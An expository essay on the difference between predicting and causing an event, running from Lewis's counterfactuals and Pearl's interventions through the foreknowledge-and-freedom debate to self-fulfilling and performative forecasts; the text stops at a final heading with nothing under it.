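# Predicting an event and causing it: what a perfect predictor does and does not bring about

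## What it is to predict an event and what it is to cause it

A prediction is a statement, or a probability, about an event that nobody has yet observed. Predicting an event is different from causing it. An astronomer who gives the date of an eclipse has no effect on the moon. The difference is harder to see when the predictor never errs, or when people hear the prediction in time to act on it. This difficulty has raised three questions. The first is how to tell a prediction that merely matches an event from one that helps to cause it. The second is how much a predictor has to know about causes in order to predict well. The third is whether the predictor in a thought experiment such as Newcomb's problem (a choice between taking one box or two, whose contents depend on an earlier prediction of that choice) needs a causal mechanism, or can simply be stipulated to be right.

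### A slip in a sealed envelope

Suppose that on Monday evening a forecaster writes "storm tomorrow" on a slip of paper, seals it in an envelope and tells nobody. A storm comes on Tuesday, and the envelope stays sealed until Wednesday. Would Tuesday have been any different if the words on the slip had been "no storm"?

If the forecaster had written "no storm" on Monday, the obvious answer is that the storm would have come on Tuesday anyway and the slip in the envelope would have been wrong. But another reasonable answer is that Tuesday would have been calm. The forecaster is good at her job, so she would have written "no storm" only if Monday's charts had looked calm, and calm charts would have meant a calm Tuesday.

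In *Causation* (1973), the philosopher David Lewis considered a working barometer. Its reading depends on the pressure, because if the pressure had been higher, the reading would have been higher. Lewis thought the pressure does not depend on the reading in the same way, because "a higher reading would have been an incorrect reading". For the reading to have been different, either the barometer or the weather would have to have been different, and a fault in one small, delicate instrument is a smaller departure from the actual world than a change in the weather. He granted in a footnote that a different wording can support the opposite answer, since it also sounds right to say that a higher reading would have been due to a higher pressure.

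Lewis (1979), *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, calls the second way of reasoning back-tracking. In its example, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask after such a quarrel, so if he did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and then Jack would help. Lewis held that each conclusion is acceptable in a suitable context, though not both together. He built his account of causation on the ordinary reading, which keeps the past as it was.

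Asking whether the slip caused the storm therefore means asking what would have happened if the slip had been different and Monday had been the same. Much of the confusion about perfect predictors comes from starting with that question and switching to the other one without noticing.

### Graphs and interventions

Causal modelling has a notation that keeps the two questions apart. A few definitions come first.

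A predictor is anything that gives a statement or a probability about an event before anyone observes it, such as a person, a barometer or a computer program. An oracle is a predictor that does nothing except answer questions. The word has this sense in AI safety, where *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) discusses an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions.

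A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from each cause to its direct effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill: knob → gas level → flame → meat. Whether an effect is direct depends on which factors the diagram includes. If it leaves out the gas level, the arrow goes straight from the knob to the flame. A common cause is an earlier factor with arrows to two later events, which makes those events correlated even if neither influences the other.

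An intervention sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. If somebody poured kerosene into the grill and lit it, the kerosene would determine the height of the flame, regardless of the knob. The new flame would change how the meat cooked, but the gas level would stay the same. On the diagram, this means erasing every arrow into the flame and keeping the others.

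The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(X) for an intervention that sets X. The conditional probability, P(Y | X), is the probability of Y among cases where we observe X, while the interventional probability, P(Y | do(X)), is the probability of Y if someone sets X.

Not every manipulation counts as an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an experimenter who looks up the atmospheric pressure and freely sets a barometer's dial to match. The dial reading still correlates with storms but doesn't cause them. Another experimenter gives patients a useless drug, and taking it correlates with recovery only because of a placebo effect.

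The philosophers James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock set conditions that exclude such cases. An intervention on X, made to test whether X causes Y, must control X completely, so that X's earlier causes no longer affect it. Neither the intervention nor anything that causes it may affect Y except through X. The intervention must also leave the other causes of Y unchanged. Setting the dial by a coin toss would normally meet these conditions. The equivalent for the sealed envelope is to choose the slip by a coin toss.

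### How a forecast and an event come to agree

F stands for the forecast and E for the event. The two can agree in four basic ways, which often combine in practice.

The forecast may influence the event (F → E). A coach tells a young player that she will not make the team. She stops training, and she does not make the team.

The event may influence the forecast (E → F). This can happen because a prediction only has to come before anyone observes the event, which may already have happened. A blood test can predict what a surgeon will find because the tumour is already there and turns the test positive. If the event is still in the future, causation would have to run backwards in time. Lewis did not rule this out in advance, since people have made some sense of time travel and precognition, but he treated such cases as exceptions to how things ordinarily go.

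A common cause C may produce both the forecast and the event (F ← C → E), as happens in much of scientific forecasting. In the sealed envelope example, C is Monday's weather. In the example of the astronomer's table, C is the earlier motions of the earth and moon, which lead to the eclipse and also, through someone's measurements, to the printed date.

F and E can also agree by luck, without any path connecting them. If 1,024 people each predict ten tosses of a fair coin, each has a one in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right. On average, one of them will, and that person's record will look exactly like a perfect predictor's.

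Replacing a prediction with a different one changes the event only if a causal path leads from the prediction to the event. A prediction and an event can be linked by such a path and also share a common cause. For example, economic conditions affect both inflation and the data a central bank uses to forecast it, and the forecast may also affect wages and prices once the bank publishes it.

### The barometer in numbers

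The barometer is a standard example of a common cause. A fall in air pressure causes both the drop in the column of mercury and the storm that comes shortly afterwards, so the causal graph is reading ← pressure → storm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* takes the example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who used it in 1969.

In an invented example, pressure is low on 20% of days, and storms come on 80% of low-pressure days and 5% of other days. The barometer is exact, so it reads low on every low-pressure day and on no others.

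Out of 1,000 days, 200 have low pressure, and 160 of those bring storms. The other 800 bring 40. That makes 200 storms in all, an ordinary storm rate of 20%. (That this equals the share of low-pressure days is an accident of the numbers.) Anyone who sees a low reading should expect a storm with probability 160/200:

P(storm | low reading) = 0.80

Now somebody jams the needle at "low" and leaves it there. All 1,000 days have a low reading, and the weather is what it would have been anyway. The calculation has to average over the pressure as it naturally occurs:

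P(storm | do(low reading)) = 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.20

Jamming the needle at "high" also gives a 20% chance of a storm. For someone who only watches the needle, the chance is 80% when it reads low and 5% when it reads high, but moving the needle does not change the chance of a storm.

The gap remains even when the barometer predicts storms perfectly. If a storm comes on every low-pressure day and on no other day, then P(storm | low reading) = 1. The interventional probability is 0.20 × 1 + 0.80 × 0 = 0.20, the same as before.

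A siren connected to the same needle, sounding whenever the reading is low, would have the same record as the storms. The low reading and the siren would occur together on 20% of days, and neither would occur on the other 80%. But P(siren | do(low reading)) = 1, because forcing the needle low sets off the siren. Two predictors can therefore have the same perfect record even though one has no influence on its event and the other controls it. Even perfect accuracy determines only the conditional probability, not the interventional one.

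*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the same point with two dice. An observer learns only their sum and difference. If the sum is 2, both dice show a one, so the difference must be 0. If someone misreports the sum as 2 on every roll, the difference is 0 only when the dice match, which has a probability of 1/6.

An action can even predict an outcome while lowering its interventional probability. In a medical example from the same chapter, 74% of the patients who take a drug survive, against 32% of those who do not, so taking the drug predicts survival fairly well. But doctors mostly prescribe it for a symptom that appears only in patients with a natural resistance to the disease, and the drug harms everyone else. If all patients had to take it, 25% would survive, and if none took it, 40% would.

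Collecting more observations of the same sort does not help either. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) proved that some uncertainty about interventions can survive any amount of passive data, and they demonstrated this with image classifiers. They trained the classifiers on 60,000 pictures of digits in which the colour of the ink went along with the size of the digit. The classifiers made no errors on new pictures of that kind, in which nobody had intervened. When the researchers edited a single digit to break the link between colour and shape, the classifiers' answers differed from the shape-based labels in 26% of cases.

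### Who learns of the prediction

When a forecast affects human events, it usually does so through somebody who hears it. A prediction is undisclosed if nobody able to affect the outcome learns of it before the outcome occurs. It is announced if people able to affect the outcome learn of it in time to react. By this definition, an eclipse table is undisclosed even if every newspaper prints it, because no reader can affect the eclipse. This is an odd use of the word, but it separates predictions that can affect the outcome through the people who hear them from those that cannot.

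The definition also shows that some predictions that seem secret are not. *From Precision Medicine to Precision Education* (2026) warns of universities that forecast how students will do. If a low forecast leads the university to give a student less support, the forecast can produce the failure it predicted. The student may never hear of the forecast, but it is not secret, because the university knows it and can affect the outcome. Measures of accuracy do not reveal the problem, because they count the forecast as correct.

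In the usual form of Newcomb's problem, the person choosing is not told the prediction. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, therefore draws no arrow from the prediction to the choice in the problem's causal graph. There is also no arrow from the choice to the prediction, because the prediction came first. The two are connected by common causes, such as the person's education and way of making decisions. The prediction determines what is in the boxes but has no effect on the choice it predicts.

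An announced forecast can be one of the causes of the outcome it predicts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) represents this by writing the probability of the outcome as P(Y | do(F)), where F is the issued forecast. This probability may change with F if the forecast is announced, but not if it is undisclosed. To be accurate, someone who announces a forecast therefore has to find a self-consistent prediction, one that is still right after people have reacted to it.

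### Always right, reliable, unable to be wrong

Descriptions of perfect predictors often fail to distinguish claims of quite different strength. The claim that a predictor has always been right is only about its record, which may be due entirely to luck or to an easy subject. A forecaster in a desert who writes "no storm" every evening will have a flawless year if no storm comes, but would have written the same words if a storm had been on its way.

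That forecaster lacks reliability. Lewis described a working barometer as one whose readings depend on the pressure across a range of alternatives. Similarly, if the facts that lead to an event had been different, a reliable predictor's prediction would have differed accordingly. Such a predictor may still err occasionally, and its reliability has limits, just as a barometer stops being reliable if someone jams the needle.

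The claim that a predictor cannot be wrong is stronger still, and it is ambiguous. It may mean that no mismatch can occur as long as the predictor works undisturbed and its own slip stays in the envelope. Or it may mean that the slip would match the weather no matter how it got there. If the second were true and people could swap slips, then P(storm | do("storm")) would be 1 and P(storm | do("no storm")) would be 0, so anyone could choose tomorrow's weather by replacing the slip. On the interventionist account, this would make the slip a cause of the weather as well as a prediction of it.

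Claims of infallibility seldom need to go that far. A more modest claim is that whatever the predictor foresees will certainly happen. People asked whether even this leaves the event any chance of turning out otherwise long before they asked about graphs. Aristotle discussed the question using the example of a sea battle.

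## Whether foreknowledge makes an event necessary, from Aristotle to the present

### The sea battle

In chapter 9 of *De Interpretatione*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle asked whether every statement about the future is already true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism* gives his puzzle modern dates. In 1900, one person says that a sea battle will take place on 1 January 2100, and another says that it will not. One of them must be right. But if it was already true in 1900 that there would be a battle, it seems that nobody can prevent it, and if it was already true that there would not be, it seems that nobody can start one. The argument works whenever the two people speak, and even if nobody says anything. The same reasoning covers every other event, so it seems to lead to fatalism, the view that nobody can ever do anything except what they actually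 do.

"Necessary" in this debate means inevitable. The argument concludes that no admiral could have prevented the sea battle, though its absence would not be a logical contradiction. The argument does not require a predictor. It relies only on the supposed truth of the statement that there will be a battle, so a written prediction sealed beforehand would add nothing.

Aristotle accepted that a battle is inevitable while it is going on, but he denied that everything that happens was inevitable beforehand. Scholars disagree about how he answered the argument that if a prediction is true, the event must happen. On one reading, he held that a prediction can be true without the event being inevitable. On another, he held that when one person predicts a battle and another denies it will happen, neither prediction is true or false yet, because nothing has settled the matter.

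The second reading complicates the meaning of "or". Aristotle insisted that there must either be a battle tomorrow or not be one, so "there will be a battle or there will not" has to be true even though neither half is. Logicians can allow this by calling the whole statement true if it comes out true in every way things may turn out. But then the truth of an "or" statement no longer depends only on the truth of its halves. "There will be a battle or there will be a football match" also joins two unsettled halves, but it is not true, because there may be neither.

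The reading also clashes with how people talk about predictions. If somebody said in 1972 that the racehorse Red Rum would win the next year's Grand National, most of us would say he was right in 1972. He could not have known it, and nothing made the win inevitable. For him to be right, Red Rum only had to win the race in 1973. This suggests a simpler answer to the puzzle, which is that the truth of a prediction depends on the event it is about, so it cannot also force the event to happen.

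### Where "necessarily" belongs

Foreknowledge of an act seems to threaten freedom more than the mere truth that the act will happen. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foreknowledge and Free Will* quotes the medieval philosopher Maimonides, who set out the worry that if God knows whether a man will be good or bad, the man is compelled to act as God knew he would. It also gives the example of a wife who knows today that her husband will choose tea over coffee at breakfast tomorrow. Since nobody can know something false, the question is whether he must choose tea.

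Write Kp for "someone knows that p" and □ for "necessarily". Two claims are easy to run together:

□(Kp → p): necessarily, if someone knows that p, then p.

Kp → □p: if someone knows that p, then p is necessary.

Necessarily, if a wife knows that her husband will choose tea, he will choose tea. This is true because of what "know" means. If he chooses coffee, she did not know he would choose tea, however sure she was. It does not follow that her knowledge makes coffee impossible for him. Philosophers call this mistaken inference a scope error, because it mistakes how much of the sentence "necessarily" covers. The two claims are easy to confuse in English, since "if she knows he'll have tea, he must have tea" can express either. The error is easier to see in other cases. For example, a bachelor must be unmarried, but that does not stop him from marrying.

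In the sixth century, Boethius's *The Consolation of Philosophy* distinguished simple necessity, such as the necessity that all humans are mortal, from conditional necessity. If you know that someone is walking, he must be walking, but he is still walking because he chose to. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas applied the same idea to the sentence "everything that God knows must be". The sentence is true if "must" applies to the whole statement, because God cannot know something that is not so, but false if "must" applies only to the thing God knows.

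Correcting the error resolves the case of the husband and his tea, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the whole problem then "evaporates". But Aquinas also considered an objection that the correction does not answer. If God has already known something, that knowledge is in the past, which nobody can now change, so it is necessary, and whatever follows from something necessary is itself necessary.

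### The argument from a fixed past

Both ideas in that objection are very old. Diodorus Cronus, who lived a little later than Aristotle, argued for fatalism from the premises that everything past and true is necessary and that the impossible does not follow from the possible. His intermediate steps are lost. The modern debate began with a 1965 paper by the philosopher Nelson Pike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foreknowledge and Free Will* (2004), which David Hunt and Linda Zagzebski revised in February 2026, gives a careful version of the argument.

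Let T be the statement that you will answer the telephone at nine tomorrow morning, and let B be the statement that God believed T yesterday. "God" here stands for any being whose beliefs cannot be false. Write N for "nobody can now do anything about the fact that". The argument then runs:

1. B. (God foresaw the call.)
2. N(B), because the past is fixed.
3. □(B → T), because God's beliefs cannot be false.
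4. N(T), because if N(B) and □(B → T), then N(T).
5. So you cannot do otherwise than answer.
6. A person who cannot do otherwise does not act freely, so you will not answer freely.

Step 4 uses the transfer principle, by which anything that strictly follows from a fixed fact is fixed too. This step does not commit the scope error, which infers that an event is necessary from the necessary link between knowledge and event alone. Step 4 relies on that link and also on a fixed fact from which the event follows. The same pattern is valid for ordinary logical necessity. If p is necessary, and p necessarily implies q, then q is necessary.

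This still does not show that the husband must have tea. His wife's belief that he will is a fixed fact about today, but it does not guarantee the tea, because she could be wrong. Her *knowledge* does guarantee it, but whether her belief counts as knowledge depends partly on what happens at breakfast. So no single fact about her is both already settled and a guarantee of the tea. An infallible belief seems to be both. An excellent forecaster, even one who in fact never errs, could still be wrong, and so poses no threat of this kind.

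None of the six steps is about causes. Pike stressed this, and thought that the argument would hold even if the action had no cause at all. It does not depend on religion either. Zagzebski (2025), in *The Incoherent Root of Theological Fatalism*, restates it for an infallible believer with no other divine attributes. She finds the result bizarre. Suppose a being that has always been correct, without being infallible, one day becomes infallible. Do all the future events that were open until then suddenly become necessary? Since the argument covers any infallible believer, a reply that works only for God leaves the question about perfect predictors where it was. (What would happen if someone altered the predictor's report is a separate matter.)

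### Knowledge outside time

Boethius's second reply was that God did not believe anything *yesterday*, because God is outside time and takes in the whole of history at once. Aquinas compared God's eternity to the centre of a circle, which faces every point on the circumference equally. If God has no past beliefs, the argument loses its premise that God's past belief is now fixed.

Zagzebski has long objected that we can no more change a timeless fact than a past one, so the argument can start from timeless facts instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is a weaker starting point, because everyone has the intuition that the past cannot be changed, while nobody has everyday intuitions about eternity. Peter van Inwagen found a more awkward problem. A timeless God could still place an object in time, such as a stone slab inscribed with the statement that van Inwagen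 will answer the phone at nine on a certain morning in 2034. The slab is now part of the past, like the prediction in the sealed envelope, but its author cannot be wrong, so the original argument applies to it.

Cyr argues in *Timelessness and Freedom* that God's timelessness helps protect freedom only if God's timeless beliefs depend on what people do. He adds that if this dependence protects freedom, it would protect it just as well if God existed in time.

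### Facts that are only partly about the past

William of Ockham, in the fourteenth century, accepted that the past is fixed but denied that every statement in the past tense is really about the past. For example, the truth of "I have just visited Paris for the last time" depends on whether the speaker ever goes back. Philosophers now call facts of this sort soft facts, and facts wholly about the past hard facts. In these terms, Ockham held that only hard facts are fixed and that God's past beliefs about the future are soft.

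On Monday night, it is a hard fact that the sealed slip reads "storm", but a soft fact that the slip is correct, because that depends on what happens on Tuesday. Ockham's reply works only if God's having believed T is like the slip's being correct. On the face of it, God's having believed T is more like the slip's reading "storm", which is a hard fact.

His modern followers have tried to define "soft fact" so that the belief counts as one. In 1967 Marilyn Adams proposed that a fact is soft if it entails something about the future. But Jack's having sat down yesterday entails that he will not sit down for the first time tomorrow, so by this test that fact is soft, and so is every other fact. Alvin Plantinga tried to do without a definition. He argued that if God exists necessarily and knows everything, B and T entail each other. Since T is plainly not a hard fact about yesterday, B cannot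 be one either. Hunt responds that similar reasoning would show free will to be compatible with God's determining everything, which people who believe in undetermined choices cannot accept.

John Martin Fischer, a leading defender of Pike's argument, objected that if God's belief were soft, the same state of God's mind would count as the belief that Jones will act if Jones does act, and as a different belief (or none) if he doesn't. Michael Nelson's 2024 answer, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, separates a belief's content from the believer's attitude to it. On this view, God has every possible content in mind whatever happens, and only his affirming or denying it depends on the future. This identifies more exactly which part of the belief is supposed to be soft, but it doesn't obviously show that the part is soft, because affirming something also looks like an event that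 took place yesterday.

### What people would freely do

The sixteenth-century Jesuit Luis de Molina tried to explain how God could know the future. He held that God knows what every free person who could exist would freely do in every situation they could be in. This is called "middle knowledge" because it stands between God's knowledge of necessary truths and his knowledge of his own will. God then decides which people and situations to create, and from that decision and his middle knowledge he knows everything that will happen. He can therefore know that you will answer the telephone without looking ahead and without making you do it.

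However, appealing to middle knowledge does not challenge any of the argument's premises. God still formed the belief before you acted, and the belief still cannot be false. Critics also doubt that middle knowledge leaves people free. Robert Adams argued that if a truth about what you would do helps explain why God created you, then something earlier than your action in the order of explanation already rules out your doing anything else. It is also as hard to see how God could know what merely possible people would freely do as how he could know the future.

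### Whether fixity carries over

That leaves the transfer principle, which few philosophers have disputed. Van Inwagen once used a looser version, about facts that nobody has any choice about, and critics soon found counterexamples. Those counterexamples do not work against the version in step 4, which requires the link between the two facts to be strictly necessary. Fabio Lampert attacks that version indirectly in a 2025 paper described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He constructs a parallel argument from God's knowledge of certain truths that could have been otherwise but that anyone can know without observation. This argument also ends in fatalism, which is absurd in that case. Lampert suspects that the transfer principle is at fault, since both arguments rely on it.

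Zagzebski asks instead what people mean when they call the past fixed. She thinks they mean that nothing can be done about it, which combines two claims, that nothing now can cause a past event and that nothing now can prevent one. Suppose the first claim also applies to whatever a past event entails. Nothing now can cause God to have believed T, and his believing T entails that you will answer the phone, so nothing now can cause you to answer it. Nobody accepts this argument, because plenty of things can cause you to answer, such as your deciding to. Fatalists argue in the same way that nothing now can prevent God's having believed T, so nothing now can prevent your answering. Zagzebski asks why anyone should trust the argument about prevention after rejecting the one about causation, when both rest on the same intuition about the past.

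She expects critics to reply that everybody agrees the future has causes, while people dispute whether anyone could bring about a different future. She answers that the transfer principle is then as disputable as fatalism itself, and cannot be used to prove it. Her argument removes the principle's main support, which was its resemblance to an uncontroversial rule about necessity. It does not refute the principle, which could still be true without being a law of logic.

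A fatalist can still ask whether being able to leave the phone ringing means being able to prevent God's belief that you would answer, since leaving it ringing would have required God to believe something different.

### Which explains which

Plantinga thought that foreknowledge does not make an event necessary, because you may have the power to do something such that, if you did it, God would not have held the belief he in fact held. Using that power would not change the past, since there would only ever have been one past, with a different belief in it. It would not cause the belief either. The conditional is of the backtracking kind that Lewis set aside in his account of causation, as in "if Tuesday had been calm, the forecaster would have written 'no storm'".

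But it is equally true that if God had believed you would not answer the telephone, you would not have answered. Deciding which depends on the other requires a notion of explanation, and most of the parties agree that your answering explains God's belief. The third-century theologian Origen wrote that God knows of things because they are going to happen, not the other way round. Trenton Merricks revived the idea in 2009 as a reply to the fatalist. His *Foreknowledge and Freedom* (2011) defended it against Fischer and Patrick Todd, who had called it a version of Ockham's reply. Later supporters have replaced the principle that the past is fixed with a narrower one, on which the past is fixed only where it does not depend on what you are about to do. They hold that God's belief about the telephone does depend on what you are about to do, so it is not fixed.

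Fischer and Neal Tognazzini object that the dependence reply assumes what it needs to prove. Even if God's belief depends on the act, it remains to be shown that the act could have been different. Todd imagines that God, foreseeing what you will do tomorrow, punished you for it yesterday. The punishment depends on the act exactly as the foreknowledge does, yet yesterday's pain is surely fixed now. Supporters of the dependence reply have answered with stories of time travel, in which intuitions about the fixed past are less firm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a bank whose alarm sends its signal back in time, so that the police are already on their way when the teller reaches for the button. People's intuitions differ on whether she can still decide not to press it, and the example requires backward causation, which the foreknowledge argument does not.

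*How We Could Have Libertarian Free Will* (Balaguer and Chan, 2025) assumes eternalism, the view that past, present and future events all equally exist. On that view, somebody's choice of ice cream in 2028 is as real as a choice made in 1939, and an all-knowing God would know about both. Balaguer and Chan argue that God would know about the 2028 choice because the person makes it, and that this does not imply that anything earlier caused it. They admit that a complete description of the universe in 2010, including God's beliefs, would entail what the person will order. If freedom required that no such description could entail the choice, the person would not be free. But they argue that this kind of freedom is not worth wanting, because a person can lack it without anything making them choose as they do.

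Hunt agrees about the direction of explanation but draws a different conclusion. He accepts that the past is fixed and that you cannot do otherwise, but denies that this makes you unfree. He models his argument on a thought experiment by Harry Frankfurt. A neurosurgeon, Black, puts a device in Jones's brain that will make her decide to kill Smith if she is about to decide against it. She decides to kill him on her own, so the device does nothing. Most people hold her responsible, although it seems she could not have decided otherwise. Hunt argues that foreknowledge is an even better example of freedom without the ability to do otherwise, since it plays no part in producing the act and involves no device that would intervene.

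### Todd's common cause

Todd, in *Foreknowledge requires determinism*, agrees that knowing about an act does nothing to bring it about. But he thinks this creates a problem for Fischer and Hunt, who hold that a person whose act God foresees cannot do otherwise even if nothing determines the act. The problem is to explain what stops him. Chains keep a prisoner from standing up by holding him down. Saying that the chains would have to be absent if he stood does not explain how they keep him from standing. A past belief that exerts no such influence, and is not a sign of anything that does, could stop a person only by working like what Todd calls a "metaphysical force field".

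Todd therefore proposes a restriction. Conditions can make someone unable to perform a basic act, such as trying to raise a hand, only if they help to cause what the person does, or might do so if the person were about to act differently. (The second clause allows for Black's device.) He then sets out three claims that cannot all be true:

- The argument from the fixed past shows that infallible foreknowledge rules out the ability to do otherwise.
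- There could be infallible foreknowledge of acts that nothing determines.
- Only causes, active or waiting, can take away someone's ability to do otherwise.

Pike, Fischer and Hunt accept the first two and have to give up the third. William Lane Craig accepts the last two and infers that the argument contains a mistake, whether or not anyone can find it. Todd gives up the claim about undetermined acts. He holds that if God infallibly foresees an act, earlier causes determine the act and also explain the foreknowledge. As a causal graph, this is belief ← determining causes → act. The causes take away the freedom, and the belief is only evidence that those causes exist. Similarly, a chemistry textbook is excellent evidence that the atomic number of hydrogen is 1, but hydrogen would have that number without the book.

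This fits well with the difference between predicting and causing, but it is only as strong as the first of the three claims. Anyone who rejects the fixed past or the transfer principle has been given no reason to accept it. Todd also admits that he cannot rule out Plantinga's view that God knows without using any method. Balaguer and Chan offer a model that directly conflicts with Todd's conclusion, in which God infallibly knows choices that nothing determines. They do not specify how God knows, and say only that knowing the future would be no harder for him than knowing what is happening inside the Sun. They say they are arguing against premises like Pike's and an earlier article by Todd, which they think assumes that only the present exists.

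Todd's conclusion holds without any theology for a predictor that works from earlier evidence. Such a predictor can be infallible only about events that are settled in advance. Suppose a forecaster's prediction on Monday depends only on Monday's facts, and she cannot be wrong. If exactly the same Monday could be followed by either a storm or a calm day, she would make the same prediction in both cases and be wrong in one. So Monday's facts must already settle what happens on Tuesday.

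A perfect record does not support the same conclusion, because it can be due to luck. Infallible prediction also does not imply that nobody would be free. Many philosophers hold that a person can act freely even when earlier causes determine the act, and they can accept everything in the last paragraph.

In almost all of these examples, the person who acts never hears the prediction. In the Gospels, however, Jesus tells Peter that Peter will deny him three times before morning, and Peter protests that he never will. Because Peter heard the prediction, it could have influenced what he did that night.

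## Forecasts that change what they forecast, from 1928

In the 1920s, advances in statistics led many economists to hope that they could forecast the economy. Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped found game theory, disagreed in his 1928 thesis, and *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts his argument. If a forecast has enough authority and reach, people act on it, and their actions change the economy it describes. Morgenstern concluded that economic theory and statistics could not produce valid public forecasts. He expected the same problem with predictions about society in general, but not with predictions about nature.

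Suppose an institute announces in spring that wheat will be scarce and expensive by autumn. Farmers sow more wheat, the harvest is large and the price falls. The institute may have been right about what would have happened if it had not published the forecast.

Morgenstern was right that a public forecast can influence the event it predicts, but the forecast can still turn out right. People's reactions may move the event towards the forecast, and a forecaster who knows how people will react can allow for their reactions.

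### The bank run and the Oedipus effect

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) described a fictional bank in 1932, the Last National Bank, which is sound until a rumour spreads one Wednesday that it is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, and the queue frightens others into joining it. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so the bank has failed by the end of Thursday. It would have survived for years without the rumour, but whoever started the rumour can now cite the failure as proof of having been right all along, which Merton called a "reign of error".

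Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a belief that is false at first but leads to behaviour that makes it come true. His main concern was racial discrimination. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions because they believed that Black workers would break strikes. After the First World War, thousands of unemployed Black workers who were shut out of the unions took jobs with employers facing strikes. Merton pointed out that this strikebreaking almost disappeared in industries where unions later admitted Black workers. That is good evidence that the exclusion had caused it, though not as good as an experiment, because the industries that opened their unions may have differed in other ways.

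Merton mentioned the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper called any influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", whether it helps to bring the event about or to prevent it. In the myth, an oracle warns a king that his son will kill him, so the parents abandon the baby, and Oedipus grows up without knowing who they are. When he hears the prophecy himself, he flees from the couple he takes for his parents, and on the road he kills a stranger who is really his father. If the oracle had kept silent, Oedipus would have grown up knowing his father.

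For a time Popper thought this effect separated the social sciences from the natural sciences, but later decided that expectations play a similar role in biology. *Popper and the Oedipus effect* argues that he never resolved the inconsistencies the effect created in his philosophy of science.

In all these cases, the prediction affects the outcome because somebody learns of it and acts on it. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, the sociologist Biggs (2011) identifies such cases by asking whether a different belief would have changed the outcome. If a pupil did well because her teacher thought her gifted and taught her better, she would have done worse had the teacher thought her mediocre. The same test applies to the slip in the sealed envelope.

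Biggs adds that at least some of the people involved must misunderstand what is happening. British drivers keep to the left because they expect others to do so, but Biggs does not count this as a self-fulfilling prophecy because the drivers know that their expectation is the only reason. He also drops Merton's requirement that the belief be false at first. When police attack an unruly crowd because they expect violence, and the crowd fights back, it may be impossible to say whether the crowd was violent beforehand. Biggs requires only that the crowd would have dispersed peacefully if the police had held back.

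### How an announced forecast can still be right

In 1954, two papers challenged the view that public forecasts defeat themselves. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote about market prices, and Herbert Simon wrote about elections. Opinion polls can draw voters towards the leading party (the bandwagon effect) or the trailing one (the underdog effect). *Forecasted economic change and the self-fulfilling prophecy in economic decision-making* cites a 1994 study in which television reports of polls shifted viewers towards the leading candidate. But Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, note that researchers disagree about how strong the two effects are.

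Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon asked whether a forecaster can find a prediction that equals the outcome it produces. The answer depends on the reaction function f(p), which gives the actual probability of the event after the forecaster announces a probability of p. In Pearl's notation, f(p) = P(event | do(announce p)).

They proved that a self-consistent prediction, one for which f(p) = p, always exists if the reaction function is continuous and the outcome has upper and lower limits. "Continuous" means that the real probability never jumps when the announced number changes by a tiny amount. For a single probability, the proof takes only a few lines. Let f be continuous, with values between 0 and 1, and let

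g(p) = f(p) − p

be the amount by which the real probability exceeds the announced one. Then:

- g(0) = f(0), which is at least 0.
- g(1) = f(1) − 1, which is at most 0.
- Since g is continuous, it cannot get from one side of 0 to the other without passing through 0. So there is some p\* with g(p\*) = 0, which means f(p\*) = p\*.

On a graph, an unbroken line that runs from the left edge of a square to the right edge without leaving the square must touch the diagonal. Forecasts of several quantities at once, such as the prices of a hundred goods, need a more general result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Under this theorem, a continuous rule that takes each point of a solid ball or cube to a point in the same ball or cube leaves at least one point where it was.

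### A bill in parliament

In an invented example, a bill has a 0.52 chance of passing if nobody publishes a forecast. Some legislators like to be on the winning side, so a higher published number brings the bill more votes:

f(p) = 0.40 + 0.30p

A forecast of 0.52 is correct until a newspaper publishes it, which changes the chance of passing to 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.52 = 0.556. Publishing 0.556 makes the real chance 0.567, and publishing 0.567 makes it 0.570. Each correction removes 70% of the remaining error, so the numbers converge to the solution of p = 0.40 + 0.30p, which is 0.40/0.70, or about 0.571. An editor who knew the reaction function could solve the equation and publish 0.571 straight away. That forecast would be correct, and publishing it would raise the bill's chances by about five percentage points.

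Repeatedly correcting a forecast does not always work. Suppose a traffic app announces that the probability of a jam on a bridge is p, and so many drivers respond that the real probability becomes f(p) = 1 − p. If the app announces 0.8, the real probability becomes 0.2. Correcting the forecast to 0.2 raises the real probability to 0.8, and the corrections alternate forever. Yet announcing 0.5 would be self-consistent, because the real probability would also be 0.5. So even when people react against a forecast, as Morgenstern feared, a correct forecast can exist.

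When the reaction function is a straight line, repeated correction converges from any starting point only if the slope is between −1 and 1. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a similar theorem about machine-learning models that engineers keep retraining on data the models have influenced. Under some technical conditions, the retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to each new model.

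### Limits of the 1954 result

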